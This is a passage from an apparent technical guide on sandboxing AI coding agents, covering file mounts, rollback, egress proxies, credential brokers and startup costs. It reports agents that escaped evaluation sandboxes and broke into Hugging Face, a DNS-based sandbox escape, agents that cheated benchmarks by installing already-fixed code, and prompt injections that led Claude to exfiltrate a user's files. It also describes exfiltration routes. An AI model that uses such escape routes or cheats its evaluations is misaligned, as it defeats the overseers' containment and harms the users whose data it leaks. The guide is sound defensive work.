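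But all of the framework's translation code becomes part of the trusted computing base, and much of it is new. The Kubernetes interface still has an alpha version number, and OpenShell moved its most important component within months. A central gateway also holds the policies and credentials for every agent, which makes it an attractive target. According to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, the gateway could start without authentication until version 0.1.6, from late October 2026. A team that writes its own script knows exactly which mounts and filters it has, and depends on facilities that many other programs have used for years.

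Direct configuration is probably the better choice for the coding agent's test step, because the tests need no network and the developer knows all the paths. But installation and the push need a name filter and a credential broker, and a developer who avoids frameworks would have to write both. Anthropic's experience with its own proxy suggests that a boundary is most likely to fail in such home-made parts, so a maintained framework seems less risky for these two steps.

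## Giving tools files and undoing their changes

The coding agent has to change source files to fix the failing test, and some of its changes may be wrong. The developer therefore has to decide how to bring the repository into the sandbox and which of the agent's changes to let out.

### Four ways to supply the files

A *bind mount* makes an existing host directory appear at a chosen place in the sandbox's file tree. The bubblewrap script supplied the repository this way. A tool's changes go directly to the real files, so the developer's editor shows them at once, but the mount keeps no earlier version to restore after a bad change.

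A *shared folder* gives a virtual machine similar access, by way of a program on the host that carries out the guest's file requests.

A *block image* is a single host file that the guest uses as a disk, like the three disks in the Firecracker example. The host only reads and writes numbered blocks in it. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent sandbox whose guest has one image for its own system and a second, read-only image with the repository's source code and Python environment.

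The developer can also give the sandbox a copy of the repository. This leaves the original intact, but somebody has to bring the useful changes back to it.

| Method | When the developer sees an edit | What the host handles | How to undo everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind mount | At once | System calls on the real files | Git or a backup |
| Shared folder | At once | The guest's file requests | Git or a backup |
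| Block image | After export | Reads and writes of numbered blocks | Delete the image |
| Copy | After export | Depends on where the copy is | Delete the copy |

A bind mount is convenient for a familiar test suite, especially with the separate layer for changes described below. A block image is better for packages nobody has vetted because it exposes less of the host.

### Read-only, read-write and no-delete

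Claude Cowork can mount a folder in three modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. Anthropic lets companies restrict which host paths their employees may mount. The running example needs only the first two modes.

A no-delete mode stops a clean-up command from removing the wrong folder. It does not by itself protect the contents of a file, because a program with write access can still empty the file. Ordinary Linux mounts have no such mode, so a framework has to add it, for example with Landlock or in the program that serves a shared folder.

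The mode suits office documents better than code, because Git, compilers and `pytest` constantly delete temporary files. Many editors also save a file by writing a new version and renaming it over the old one.

### Symbolic links

A *symbolic link* is a file that redirects programs to another path. Anthropic warns that a program must resolve links before it checks whether a path is allowed.

Suppose a file tool in the harness may read only inside `/home/dev/shop`, and the repository contains a symbolic link named `notes` that points to the developer's `.ssh` directory. A tool that checks only the text of the path would allow someone to read an SSH key through `/home/dev/shop/notes`. If the tool resolves the link before checking, it gets a path under `/home/dev/.ssh` and refuses the read.

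Resolving a path before checking it is still unsafe if confined code can replace a directory with a link after the check but before the file is opened. On Linux, the `openat2` system call prevents this with the option `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. The kernel then resolves the path and opens the file in one operation, which fails if the path leads outside the starting directory.

The link does no harm inside the bubblewrap sandbox, because the kernel follows it within the sandbox's own file tree, where the `.ssh` directory does not exist. The risk comes from host programs that read the workspace, such as the harness's file tools, a backup job, or the code that copies results back.

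### Capturing changes in a separate layer

With *copy-on-write*, the original files stay unchanged and each change is stored separately. Linux's overlayfs does this by combining a read-only lower layer and a writable upper layer into one directory that programs see. The first time a program changes a file from the lower layer, the kernel copies it to the upper layer and changes the copy. If a program deletes a file from the lower layer, the kernel puts a marker in the upper layer that hides the original.

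Bubblewrap supports overlayfs from version 0.11. In the earlier script, the developer replaces `--bind "$REPO" "$REPO"` with:

```
--overlay-src "$REPO" --overlay "$CHANGES" "$SCRATCH" "$REPO"
```

`$CHANGES` is a directory for the upper layer, and `$SCRATCH` is an empty directory that overlayfs needs on the same file system as `$CHANGES`. Both must be outside the repository. The developer should not edit the original files during the run, because overlayfs does not define what programs see if the lower layer changes.

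After the agent's attempt at the failing test, the upper layer might contain:

| What happened in the sandbox | What the upper layer contains |
|---|---|
| The agent corrected `src/login.py` | A copy of the file with the correction |
| The agent deleted `tests/test_expiry.py` | A marker that hides the file |
| `pytest` saved its cache | A new `.pytest_cache` directory |
| A package created a file that Git ignores | That file |
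| The tests read 400 source files | Nothing |

The developer probably wants the first change, should question the second and can discard the rest. The layer is a more complete record than `git diff`, which omits untracked files.

### Commit, abort or keep

Sandlock, the process sandbox by Wang and Zheng, includes this choice in its policy. When a command ends, `COMMIT` merges the captured changes into the real directory, `ABORT` discards them, and `KEEP` leaves them in place for inspection. A dry run shows the changes before they take effect.

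The coding agent could use all three. An exploratory test run should end in `ABORT`, since the developer needs only its output. The attempted fix should end in `KEEP`, so the developer can read the changes and merge the good ones. Automatic `COMMIT` is best for routine steps whose results are easy to check, such as running a code formatter.

Sandlock can capture changes in two ways, and neither needs root access or a mount namespace for the tool. By default, its supervisor intercepts calls that open, create, rename or delete files and redirects writes to the upper layer. When a program lists a directory, the supervisor merges the two layers in the reply. The alternative is BranchFS, a file system built for this purpose, which avoids sending every file call through the supervisor. It can also cap the storage a task uses, which would enforce the specification's 20 GB limit.

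Wang and Zheng's ten checks did not cover commit or abort, so a team that depends on `ABORT` should test it on a disposable repository.

### Files that run later on the host

Merging a change also moves it out of the sandbox. If the agent, or a package it installed, has altered a build script, the script will run on the host with the developer's full rights the next time the developer builds the project, even if the sandbox enforced every rule correctly.

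| File | When it runs or takes effect | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Git hooks and Git configuration | When the developer uses Git in that directory | Keep them read-only, or apply the changes to a fresh clone |
| Build scripts, test files and package scripts | At the next build, test run or installation | Review them, and keep running them in a sandbox |
| Editor and agent settings | When the developer opens the project | Keep them read-only |
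| Workflow files for automated builds | On the build server after a push, often with its credentials | Require a separate review |
| Compiled programs | When somebody starts them | Discard them and rebuild from reviewed source |
| Instruction files for agents, such as `CLAUDE.md` | When the next agent session loads them | Review them as carefully as code |

Instruction files contain only text, but Anthropic lists them and mounted workspaces among the places where planted instructions can survive from one session to the next.

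Opening a project can be enough to run a command stored in it. In the three flaws reported to Anthropic, Claude Code processed material from a repository before asking the user whether to trust the folder. In the most direct case, this was a settings file that could define a *hook*, a command that the harness runs automatically. Anthropic fixed the flaws by not parsing or executing project settings until the user has accepted the trust prompt.

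This fix protects a developer who opens a stranger's repository. It gives less protection against changes made during a task, because the developer trusted the folder before the agent began. To guard against those changes, the developer needs the read-only mounts or a review before the merge.

### Why files and memory belong together

Discarding a layer restores files, but running programs keep their memory. Suppose the test suite has started a temporary database in the sandbox. If the developer restores only the database's files, it may continue with records in memory that no longer match the disk. Restoring only its memory may leave the database looking for files that later steps have changed. Dong and colleagues therefore argue that a sandbox must save and restore files and memory together.

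Agent products differ in how much they restore. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems and found three scopes:

- Framework state: the conversation, task progress and intermediate results, as in LangGraph and CrewAI.
- Workspace state: mainly the project's files, as in Cline and Hermes.
- Operating-system or virtual-machine state: files, memory and running processes, as in E2B.

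A product can correctly restore everything it covers and still leave the agent with a false belief. In one example, an agent patches a vulnerable file, runs the tests and records that they passed. A rollback then returns the file to its state before the patch but keeps the record, so the agent may submit the vulnerable version as tested. Cline lets users restore files and task history separately, so they can easily create such a mismatch. Hermes skips files larger than 10 MB by default, so even its file restore can be incomplete.

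Wu and colleagues tested five systems on 347 recorded benchmark tasks (1,735 runs) and report that recovery failures were common in every kind of design, though their form varied. The runs show how often the conditions for a failure arise, not how often attackers exploit them.

Saving the whole virtual machine does not solve this problem in the running example, because the harness and its log are outside the machine. The harness can instead store a hash of the source files with each test result and ignore the result if the hash no longer matches. It should also count rollbacks, because an agent that can restore and retry without limit will eventually pass an unreliable test without repairing anything.

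### DeltaBox

Some agents roll back often because they use *tree search*, in which an agent tries several possible repairs and returns to an earlier point when one fails. Each return needs the files and memory from that point, and saving both in full takes too long. Dong and colleagues found that an average of 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the file system changed between steps in such searches. DeltaBox saves only these changes.

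It creates a checkpoint while the agent waits for the model's next reply:

1. The agent's process calls `fork`, and DeltaBox freezes the copy as a template for this point.
2. *DeltaFS*, a modified overlayfs, makes the current upper layer read-only and puts an empty one on top.
3. In the background, the Linux tool CRIU saves the process's state as a file, in case DeltaBox later has to remove the template to free memory.
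4. A coordinator registers the files and memory as one checkpoint. If something crashes before this step, the incomplete checkpoint never becomes available.

To return to an earlier point, DeltaBox ends the current process, switches to the layers recorded for that point and forks a new process from its template. The new process receives no commands until both it and the layers are ready.

Standard overlayfs cannot do step 2 because its layers are fixed at mount time, and the agent's open files prevent remounting. DeltaFS changes the layers while the file system is in use and redirects each open file to the right layer when a program next uses it. It also relies on XFS's ability to share unchanged blocks between files, so a small edit to a large file copies only the 4 KB blocks it touches.

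For the experiments, the researchers replayed searches for repairs to real Python projects such as Django and SymPy. A search had 30 iterations and averaged 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores. The table combines the resulting averages with the general ranges they give for simpler methods:

| Method | Files | Memory | Time to save | Time to restore | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directory copy | Yes | No | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s | Range |
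| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | Yes | No | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s | Range |
| Firecracker snapshot | No | Yes | 0.2–2 s | 120–700 ms | Range |
| Directory copy, then repeating all earlier commands | Yes | Rebuilt | 313 ms | 14.2 s | Measured |
| Firecracker and disk snapshots | Yes | Yes | 648 ms | 2.57 s | Measured |
| File copy and CRIU | Yes | Yes | 568 ms | 610 ms | Measured |
| E2B | Yes | Yes | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | Measured |
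| DeltaBox | Yes | Yes | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms | Measured |

The file system Btrfs and the volume manager LVM keep old blocks when programs write new ones, so their snapshots are fast. These snapshots may be all a developer needs if no running program has to survive the rollback.

The comparison with E2B and Firecracker somewhat favours DeltaBox because those systems restore a whole virtual machine, while DeltaBox restores processes inside one that is already running. DeltaBox also restores over 300 times faster than file copying with CRIU, which has nearly the same scope. If DeltaBox has removed the template and must use the CRIU file, restoring takes 9.3 ms.

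Over complete searches, DeltaBox added 1 to 2% to the time taken by the model and its actions, while E2B added 64 to 86%. DeltaBox can also start many copies from one template for training, taking 0.55 to 5.1 ms per copy for up to 64 copies.

DeltaBox uses more memory to achieve this speed. Without limits, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints, so DeltaBox can cap the number of templates and delete checkpoints that the search can no longer reach. In one measurement, 77% of checkpoints followed commands that only read files. DeltaBox can skip these checkpoints and repeat the commands after a restore.

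DeltaBox's checkpoints do not include files outside the task's repository, so a package installed elsewhere in the guest would survive a rollback. All branches of a search share one guest kernel, and hostile code in one branch could attack the others through it. DeltaBox passed all 61 of the researchers' correctness checks, but these tested file operations, not resistance to attack.

A developer with a single failing test will rarely roll back often enough to need DeltaBox. An overlay layer and a fresh test process are simpler and require trusting less new code.

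### Clones that share secrets

Services also use snapshots to start many environments quickly from one prepared state. Every clone then begins with the same memory, including any passwords, identifiers or random-number state. If two clones generate an encryption key from the same random state, they can produce the same key. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) notes that clones may also share a memory layout, which weakens the common defence of placing programs at unpredictable addresses. The paper suggests replacing the snapshot periodically.

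A guest can detect that it has been cloned from its *VM Generation ID*, a random 128-bit number that the hypervisor places in the guest's memory. According to UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, the number changes when somebody clones a machine or restores it to an earlier state, but not after a pause, a reboot or a move to another host. Firecracker's *random for clones* explains that Firecracker writes a new number whenever it resumes a snapshot. Linux has used the number to reseed its random number generator since version 5.18, or since 6.10 on systems that describe their hardware with a device tree.

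The kernel does not refresh the random number generators inside ordinary programs. FOSDEM's *#snapsafety*, a conference talk, warns that two clones can therefore still produce identical "random" values in these programs, and that they can also use the same network configuration. DeltaBox's templates raise a related problem. Forking a process does not restore the virtual machine, so Firecracker would not change the number that triggers the kernel's refresh.

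AWS's *Working with snapshots* tells developers to create identifiers, secrets and random values only after a clone has started, and to replace any that already exist. Programs should take randomness from the kernel through `/dev/urandom`, and those that use the OpenSSL encryption library need a version adapted for snapshots. For the coding agent, the developer should take the snapshot after installing packages but before any token enters the environment, then give each clone a new token.

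Firecracker does not guarantee that a guest's network connections survive a restore, and its support for restoring vsock is incomplete. The harness should therefore be built to reconnect to the program that runs its commands after a restore.

### What a rollback cannot recall

A rollback restores only what the sandbox controls, so it cannot recall a sent email or undo a push to a remote Git server. Dong and colleagues note that an agent can safely repeat some requests, such as package downloads, but that undoing changes to a remote database requires support from the service, for example a transaction that it can cancel.

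A restored agent may also repeat the action because it no longer remembers doing it. Services often detect duplicate requests by their identifiers, but a language model may write a new request with a different identifier instead of resending the original. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with Claude Code, an open model and a simulated bank. The agent made a duplicate transfer in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

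They also found that a restored agent could use a single-use approval twice if the service checked only its signature. A service that kept a list of used approvals refused every attempt to reuse one. The experiments were small, and the approval test in which reuse succeeded had only two attempts, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the particular bank or model.

Zheng and colleagues propose a proxy that records every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the record, returning the recorded answer if the call is a repeat and blocking it if it differs. They did not build the proxy, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be manipulated by an attack. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the developer commits the file changes, but Sandlock does not yet do this.

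In the running example, the simplest precaution is to push last, after the developer has inspected and committed the changes. The harness should record the push and the used approval in its own log, which a rollback must not change, and check that log before pushing again. If the fix turns out to be wrong, the developer can delete the branch or add a correcting commit, but colleagues may already have downloaded the code and a build server may have run it.

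## Giving tools network access and credentials

The tests in the running example need no network, and the bubblewrap script gives them none. Installation and the push each need an outside service. The developer can start both with an empty network and add one path, which is safer than starting with a full connection and trying to block everything else. The path leads to a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the tools and refuses any that the policy forbids.

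### Building the one path

On Linux, an empty network namespace blocks all network traffic but not named UNIX sockets, so the launcher can mount the proxy's socket in the sandbox. Few tools can talk to a proxy over such a socket, so a small relay inside listens on a local port and forwards the traffic. Anthropic uses this design in Claude Code. For the install step, the earlier script would mount the dependency list `$DEPS` instead of the repository, make `$PACKAGES` writable and end like this:

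```
  --bind "$PROXY_SOCKET" /tmp/proxy.sock \
  --setenv HTTPS_PROXY http://127.0.0.1:3128 \
  sh -c 'socat TCP-LISTEN:3128,bind=127.0.0.1,fork \
           UNIX-CONNECT:/tmp/proxy.sock &
         exec pip install --target "$0" -r "$1"' "$PACKAGES" "$DEPS"
```

The variable `HTTPS_PROXY` only gives `pip` the proxy's address. A program that ignores the variable can't bypass the proxy, because the namespace has no other route. If the launcher also blocks UNIX sockets with a seccomp filter, the relay has to start before the filter applies.

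On macOS, the sandbox shares the machine's loopback interface, so the Seatbelt profile denies all network access except to the proxy's port:

```
(allow network-outbound (remote ip "localhost:3128"))
```

A virtual machine with no network card can reach a proxy on the host over vsock. In Tracekit Box, Ghosh runs a forwarder in the guest that passes requests to the proxy this way, and each virtual machine has its own proxy.

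Tools that cannot use a proxy can use a filtered virtual interface instead. *Locked-down defences*, the notes for one such setup, describes a network namespace that the tool `pasta` connects to the internet, with private address ranges blocked. The filter's stated purpose is to keep a compromised session away from internal hosts and laboratory devices. SSH and database drivers can work over this interface, but the filter checks only addresses. The coding agent's source code must also be kept from reaching the public internet, which requires a stricter filter.

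A firewall can also force traffic through a proxy without a separate namespace. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark that runs coding agents under strict policies, uses a firewall rule to reject any traffic from the agent's user account that bypasses the proxy, including traffic from child processes. The rule works only while the processes stay under that account, so the benchmark also sets `no_new_privs` and removes all capabilities.

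When a proxy is the only route to the network, some tools stop working. According to Anthropic, `curl`, `npm` and `git` over HTTPS work in Claude Code's sandbox once their host is allowed, but plain `ssh` and most database drivers cannot connect at all. `git` over SSH works on Linux but fails on macOS, so the coding agent should push over HTTPS.

### One package download

In Tracekit Box, a package download goes through these steps:

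1. `pip` connects to the forwarder in the guest and asks for a tunnel to `pypi.org` on port 443. The forwarder passes the request to the host.
2. The proxy finds the host and port on its allowlist. It looks up the name itself and checks that the address is a public one.
3. A separate program on the host approves the connection, and the proxy connects to the address it has just checked.
4. `pip` begins the encrypted session. Its first message contains the server's name in readable form. The proxy closes the connection if this differs from the name in step 1.
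5. `pip` checks the registry's certificate and reads the package's index page. The proxy relays this traffic without being able to read it.
6. The index page points to a file on a second host, `files.pythonhosted.org`, and `pip` repeats the steps for that host. An allowlist with only `pypi.org` would fail here.

Ghosh's automated test of such an installation took 2.25 seconds and succeeded.

Suppose the package's install script tries to contact a host chosen by its author. Tracekit Box holds the connection for up to two minutes so that a person at the host machine can approve it, or refuses it at once if the operator has chosen to inspect all traffic. The benchmark in *Permission Denied* always refuses the connection. Claude Code normally asks the user, but in `bypassPermissions` mode it allows unlisted hosts unless `strictAllowlist` or a company-wide lock is on.

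In March 2026, Docker's *Network policies*, the documentation for an experimental microVM sandbox, described a default that permits access to the whole public internet. Its mode names also reverse common usage, since "allowlist mode" allows everything except listed hosts and "denylist mode" blocks everything except listed hosts. A reviewer should check what happens to an unlisted host instead of relying on the mode's name.

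### What a rule can check at each level

| The rule names | What can enforce it | What it cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| A port | Landlock | Any two servers that use the same port |
| An address | A firewall, or a supervisor such as Sandlock's | Sites that share an address |
| A host name | A proxy | The different services and accounts on that host |
| An HTTP method and path | A proxy that decrypts the traffic | Good and bad content in a permitted request |

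Address rules are the simplest to implement after port rules, but the addresses must be kept current. For Kubernetes network policies, *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents in a healthcare company, describes two ways to do this: regular updates or a controller that follows name lookups. Podala Narasimha recommends such a controller, from the networking software Cilium. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock looks up each permitted name once at the start and keeps the result. This prevents a name from later leading to a different address, but it rules out wildcards such as "every subdomain of this site", since Sandlock needs every address in advance.

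A host name rule can also be inexact, because large providers serve many sites from the same machines, and the encrypted part of a request may name a different site from the readable part. Step 4 above compares only the two readable names. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to compare the encrypted name as well.

The proxy can decrypt traffic only if the sandbox trusts the proxy's certificate authority. When `pip` connects, the proxy presents its own certificate for `pypi.org`, reads the request, and forwards it to the real registry over a second encrypted connection. This lets the proxy allow downloads from a host while refusing uploads to it.

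Programs that accept only one particular certificate will fail if a proxy decrypts their traffic. Docker's sandbox decrypts traffic by default and offers a bypass for such programs. With the bypass, the proxy still checks the host and port but can no longer add credentials or detect a mismatch inside the encrypted request. Decryption also makes the proxy a more valuable target, because it then handles readable passwords and source code. Tracekit Box limits the damage by giving each virtual machine its own certificate authority, valid only for the hosts that need a secret.

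This parsing adds errors. Six of Ghosh's nine findings from testing with random input were in the proxy, and the most serious could have sent a real credential to the wrong site. Decryption is therefore worthwhile where the policy needs to distinguish between requests or add a credential, and less so where a host name is enough.

### Name lookups, local services and metadata addresses

Looking up a domain name sends it to other servers, including one that the domain's owner controls. Confined code could therefore leak data by looking up a name that contains it, without ever connecting to the domain. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report of a training sandbox that failed to confine an agent because its network filter did not cover name lookups. The sandbox should have no access to name lookups. The proxy should look up a name only after checking that the policy allows it, since looking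 up a forbidden name would send out the same data.

Podala Narasimha's network policy lets agents use the cluster's name server. An operator who copies the policy should also restrict which names that server will look up for agents.

The proxy must also check the address that a lookup returns. Because it runs on the host, it can reach the developer's database, other local services and the office network. If an allowed name pointed to one of these, a proxy that checked only the name would connect the sandbox to it. The address behind the name could also change between the check and the connection, another race between checking and use. Tracekit Box avoids this race by looking up each name once and connecting to the address it checked.

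On cloud servers, a more dangerous destination is the *metadata service*, which most providers offer at a fixed address, usually `169.254.169.254`. Programs on a server can use it to get information about that server, often including temporary credentials for its cloud account. A package script that reached this address could obtain the server's permissions, which the developer never meant to give it. In *Caging the Agents*, the agents that audit security are allowed to contact this service, so their operator needs to keep the account's permissions very narrow.

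Products treat these addresses differently:

- Tracekit Box refuses local, private and metadata addresses whatever the allowlist contains. On many rented servers, the operator must also list the server's own public address, because the host cannot see it on any of its network interfaces.
- Claude Code's proxy has refused names that lead only to local addresses since version 2.1.284. It still allows a permitted name that leads to a private office network, and it skips the check when traffic goes through a company proxy.
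- Docker's sandbox blocks private and local ranges by default, but skips this check for hosts on the allowlist.

The coding agent's database is also a local service. In Claude Code on macOS, one setting lets sandboxed commands connect to the local machine, but it opens every local port. On Linux, that setting doesn't affect connections to the host, and Anthropic suggests running the command outside the sandbox, which removes all of the sandbox's limits. The specification avoids both problems by keeping the database's MCP server on the host, so the sandbox needs no exception for local addresses.

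### What an allowed destination permits

Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's servers because it cannot work without them. Outside researchers reported a case to Anthropic in which hidden instructions in a user's folder led Claude to send other files from that folder to an attacker through those servers. The proxy allowed the transfer because it checked only the destination, and the virtual machine worked as designed.

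Anthropic now advises treating each allowlist entry as permission to use every function the destination offers. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a set of places Claude could connect to. To fix Cowork, the company added a proxy that passes requests to its servers only if they carry the session's own token, so requests made under another account now fail.

One limitation of the repair is that its proxy runs inside the virtual machine, where code that gained administrator rights might be able to interfere with it. Anthropic put it there because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork requests from others. Tracekit Box's proxy also identifies which virtual machine each request comes from, but it runs on the host, where the guest cannot change it.

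In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security evaluations reached the internet through a package service they were permitted to use and broke into Hugging Face's systems (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). A rule that restricts only destinations would not have prevented this, according to *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting coding benchmarks from the agents they test. OpenAI is now building its network so that taking over one supporting service is not enough to reach the internet.

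A team that runs its own package mirror should treat it as part of the trusted computing base, even though it may look like office infrastructure. The mirror needs prompt updates and egress rules that let it contact only the registries it copies. Sandboxes should have read-only access, because tasks that can write to the same mirror can pass data to each other through it.

Some permitted services forward requests by design. Ghosh warns that the main download service for Go packages fetches from whatever host the package's name specifies, so an agent could use it to pass data to a server of its choice. Code-hosting sites carry a similar risk because anyone can open an account and receive uploads. Docker and Anthropic warn against allowing all of `github.com` for this reason.

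Long general-purpose lists are convenient but grant broad access. The benchmark in *Permission Denied* uses 205 entries, adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web. A list that long is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs one policy for many tasks. The coding agent needs only three hosts, and never all three in the same step.

### Keeping credentials outside

An audit described in *Caging the Agents* found 12 API keys in a shell start-up file and a configuration file that every user on the machine could read. Any program the agents started could have copied the keys. The company moved its secrets to a credential proxy beside each agent's container, so the container no longer holds them.

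The specification calls such a proxy a credential broker. Like Airlock's supervisor, the proxy in Tracekit Box gives the tool only a placeholder and replaces it with the real token in outgoing requests. It does this only in one header, and only for hosts specified by exact name. The proxy blocks the request if it finds the placeholder anywhere else in traffic it can read. It also removes the real token from replies, in case a server repeats it.

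Anthropic offers a similar feature in Claude Code, with two defaults that developers should change:

- If the developer doesn't name the hosts for a token, the proxy adds the token to requests to every allowed host that contain the placeholder. Each token should have its own list (`injectHosts`).
- If the developer gives a pattern for finding the secret in a file and it matches nothing, commands can read the real file. Setting `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny` prevents this.

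The broker has to decrypt the traffic to replace a placeholder, and some services require a further step. Requests to Amazon's cloud carry a signature computed from their contents and the secret key, so the broker has to sign them again. Claude Code's proxy can do this for ordinary requests but not for streaming uploads.

A broker prevents code from stealing a token, but the code can still use it for anything the token permits at the named host. The token itself therefore needs limits:

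- A *narrow* token covers one repository and only the necessary actions, so misuse cannot spread to other projects.
- A *short-lived* token expires soon after the task, so a leaked copy quickly becomes worthless.
- A *revocable* token can be cancelled without cancelling the developer's own access.

Cowork's virtual machine receives a token for each session. The token has fewer rights than the user's own, and Anthropic can revoke it separately.

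For a push, the broker also has to parse Git's protocol, because the method and path of a push over HTTPS identify the repository, but the branch name is in the body. Anthropic uses a dedicated Git proxy for Claude Code on the web. The `git` program in the sandbox logs in to the proxy with a limited-scope credential. The proxy checks that credential and the contents of the push, including the branch, and only then adds the real token.

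*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) describes a gateway that the agent sees in place of the real repository. The gateway is a "delayed" proxy, so the agent can finish its push before anything reaches the real server. This suits the running example because the developer can read the changes at the gateway before releasing them.

### The egress policy for the coding agent

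The complete policy has three steps. The push happens in a fresh clone that contains only the changes the developer has approved, and no code from the repository runs there.

```
every step
  default       refuse without asking
  protocol      HTTPS on port 443; no name lookups, no UDP
  addresses     refuse local, private and metadata addresses
                and the host's own, whatever the name

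install
  hosts         pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org
  requests      GET and HEAD only, with no login or token
  credentials   none

test
  hosts         none; start neither the relay nor the proxy

push, after the developer's approval
  host          git.example.com
  requests      GET  /team/shop.git/info/refs?service=git-receive-pack
                POST /team/shop.git/git-receive-pack
  branch        agent/fix-test-1, which must be new
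  credentials   the broker adds a token for this repository only,
                issued at approval and revoked after the push
                or after 15 minutes

outside the sandbox
  harness       the model's provider; web tools off
  MCP server    the local database, with a read-only account
```

During installation, the proxy refuses logins, as Cowork's repair does, because code could otherwise use somebody else's account at the registry. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to enforce this and the limit on methods, so the developer has to give `pip` the proxy's certificate. If that is too much work, allowing connections only to the two hosts still gives most of the protection, because PyPI accepts uploads at a different host.

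The test step starts no proxy, so a mistake in handling an empty allowlist, such as the one GitLab lists for sandbox-runtime, cannot give it network access.

The harness's web tools are off because they do not follow the sandbox's network rules. In Claude Code, if a user permits the web tool to read a documentation site, the sandbox also lets shell commands reach that site.

The policy permits some harm at each step even when every rule is enforced. The registry can deliver a hostile package, and the package's script may leave altered code that the tests then run. A `GET` request can carry data in its path, although during installation the script can read little beyond the dependency list, and only the registry receives the data. The agent may also cheat with a permitted download. Houlamy and colleagues mention evaluations in which agents installed newer versions of the code that already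 contained the fix.

The tests cannot send anything themselves, but the harness sends their output, including any private data they print, to the model's provider. The output can also contain text that misleads the model into making another tool call. The harness sends database rows to the provider too, so the read-only account should have access only to the tables the task needs.

The push can carry anything that fits in a commit, including copied database rows, private data disguised as test values, and harmful code. Everyone with access to the repository can then read the commit, and a build server may run its code using the server's own credentials. The proxy can check which repository and branch the push goes to, but only the developer's review can catch a problem in the commit's contents.

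## Choosing a boundary by startup time, memory and slowdown

The overhead of a boundary depends on how often the harness starts it and how much the harness has to set up inside it, and these often matter more than the isolation mechanism. Memory is mainly a problem when many agents share one machine.

### Startup times

Wang and Zheng, who built Sandlock, list approximate startup times for several boundaries, including firejail, a launcher similar to bubblewrap. The table shows how much time each boundary would add if the coding agent ran 200 commands and the harness started a fresh environment for each.

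| Boundary | One start | 200 starts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | 1.2 s | Measured |
| Bubblewrap or firejail | 30 ms | 6 s | No measurement described |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | 20 s | No measurement described |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 40 s | No measurement described |
| Rootless Docker | 300 ms | 60 s | Docker running as root took about 260 ms |

Wang and Zheng timed `/bin/echo`, a program that does almost nothing, on a workstation with an AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor and 8 GB of memory, and took the median of 20 runs. The sandbox accounted for about 5 of Sandlock's 6 ms. Wang and Zheng had an interest in the result, and some of the other figures may be optimistic. Ghosh, for example, cites "low hundreds of milliseconds" for Firecracker.

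Even a minute of total startup time is a short delay for an agent that works unattended. In the coding runs that Zheng and colleagues recorded, shell commands took 4 to 6 seconds on average. At that rate, 200 commands take 13 to 20 minutes, and starting Docker for each one adds about a minute, or 5 to 8%.

Independent measurements suggest that preparing the environment takes much longer than starting the boundary. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a sandbox service for short Python scripts, reports that a container took 17.4 seconds to become ready when its image was not yet on the host. Downloading and unpacking the layer with three packages took 15.0 seconds, while starting the container and importing those packages took 2.1 seconds.

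Large images are slow even when they are already on the machine. Zheng and colleagues used rootless Podman containers with images averaging 3.5 GB, and initialisation took 31 to 48% of each task's total time. Most of that went on changing the ownership of the image's files to suit the container's user namespace. (One of these researchers also co-wrote Sandlock, but the study did not test it.)

Rebuilding an environment also means restoring the agent's files. Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) report the total time this took in live agent runs with *TenonAgent*, a system that removes idle sandboxes to free memory. That averages about 2.0 seconds per removal for software tasks and 4.3 seconds for data analysis. Rebuilding this way after each of 200 commands would add 7 to 14 minutes.

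### A fresh environment or one for the session

An environment that lasts for the whole session incurs this overhead only once, but it carries state from call to call. A process left over from one test run may hold a port that the next run needs. A leftover temporary file may make a broken test pass. A hostile package can leave a program running to steal data that appears later. Memory use can also grow. When agents in the recorded runs repeated the same test command, up to 502 MB remained in use afterwards.

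However, some of this state is the agent's work, such as edits and installed packages, which it needs in the next call. Nobody can prepare all of the packages in advance. Sivaraman and colleagues found that the agent imported new packages after its first turn in 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions they examined.

Readie is designed to match the speed of a kept environment without carrying over state from earlier runs. It stores a small set of memory snapshots, each with some common packages already loaded, and starts every script in a fresh clone of the snapshot expected to be ready soonest. On the researchers' machine, restoring took about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, so a 32 MB snapshot takes 0.42 seconds. A package missing from the snapshot has to load from disk, which can take seconds, while an unneeded one slows the restore. The researchers report that Readie started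 scripts 3 to 22 times faster than existing methods with the same storage. Those scripts came mostly from data science, where a few packages recur constantly, so a repository with unusual dependencies would probably gain less.

Sandlock has a similar feature for a single machine. It initialises a program once and then forks confined copies, taking about 0.5 ms for each. This is useful for running many small tests that need the same large library, although every copy inherits whatever the first process held in memory.

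For the coding agent, two boundaries with different lifetimes work better than either extreme. The harness can start one microVM for the test step, run each command inside it in a fresh bubblewrap sandbox, and stop the microVM when the step ends. By the figures above, this adds about 6 seconds across 200 commands. Background processes end with each command, and only the working copy carries over to the next. Installation and the push still need their own microVMs.

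A long-running MCP server is better suited to a persistent environment. *AgentBound* (2025) describes containers for MCP servers and reports that startup took longer, but operations then took less than a millisecond longer than outside a container, on both macOS and Debian Linux.

### Slowdown while a tool runs

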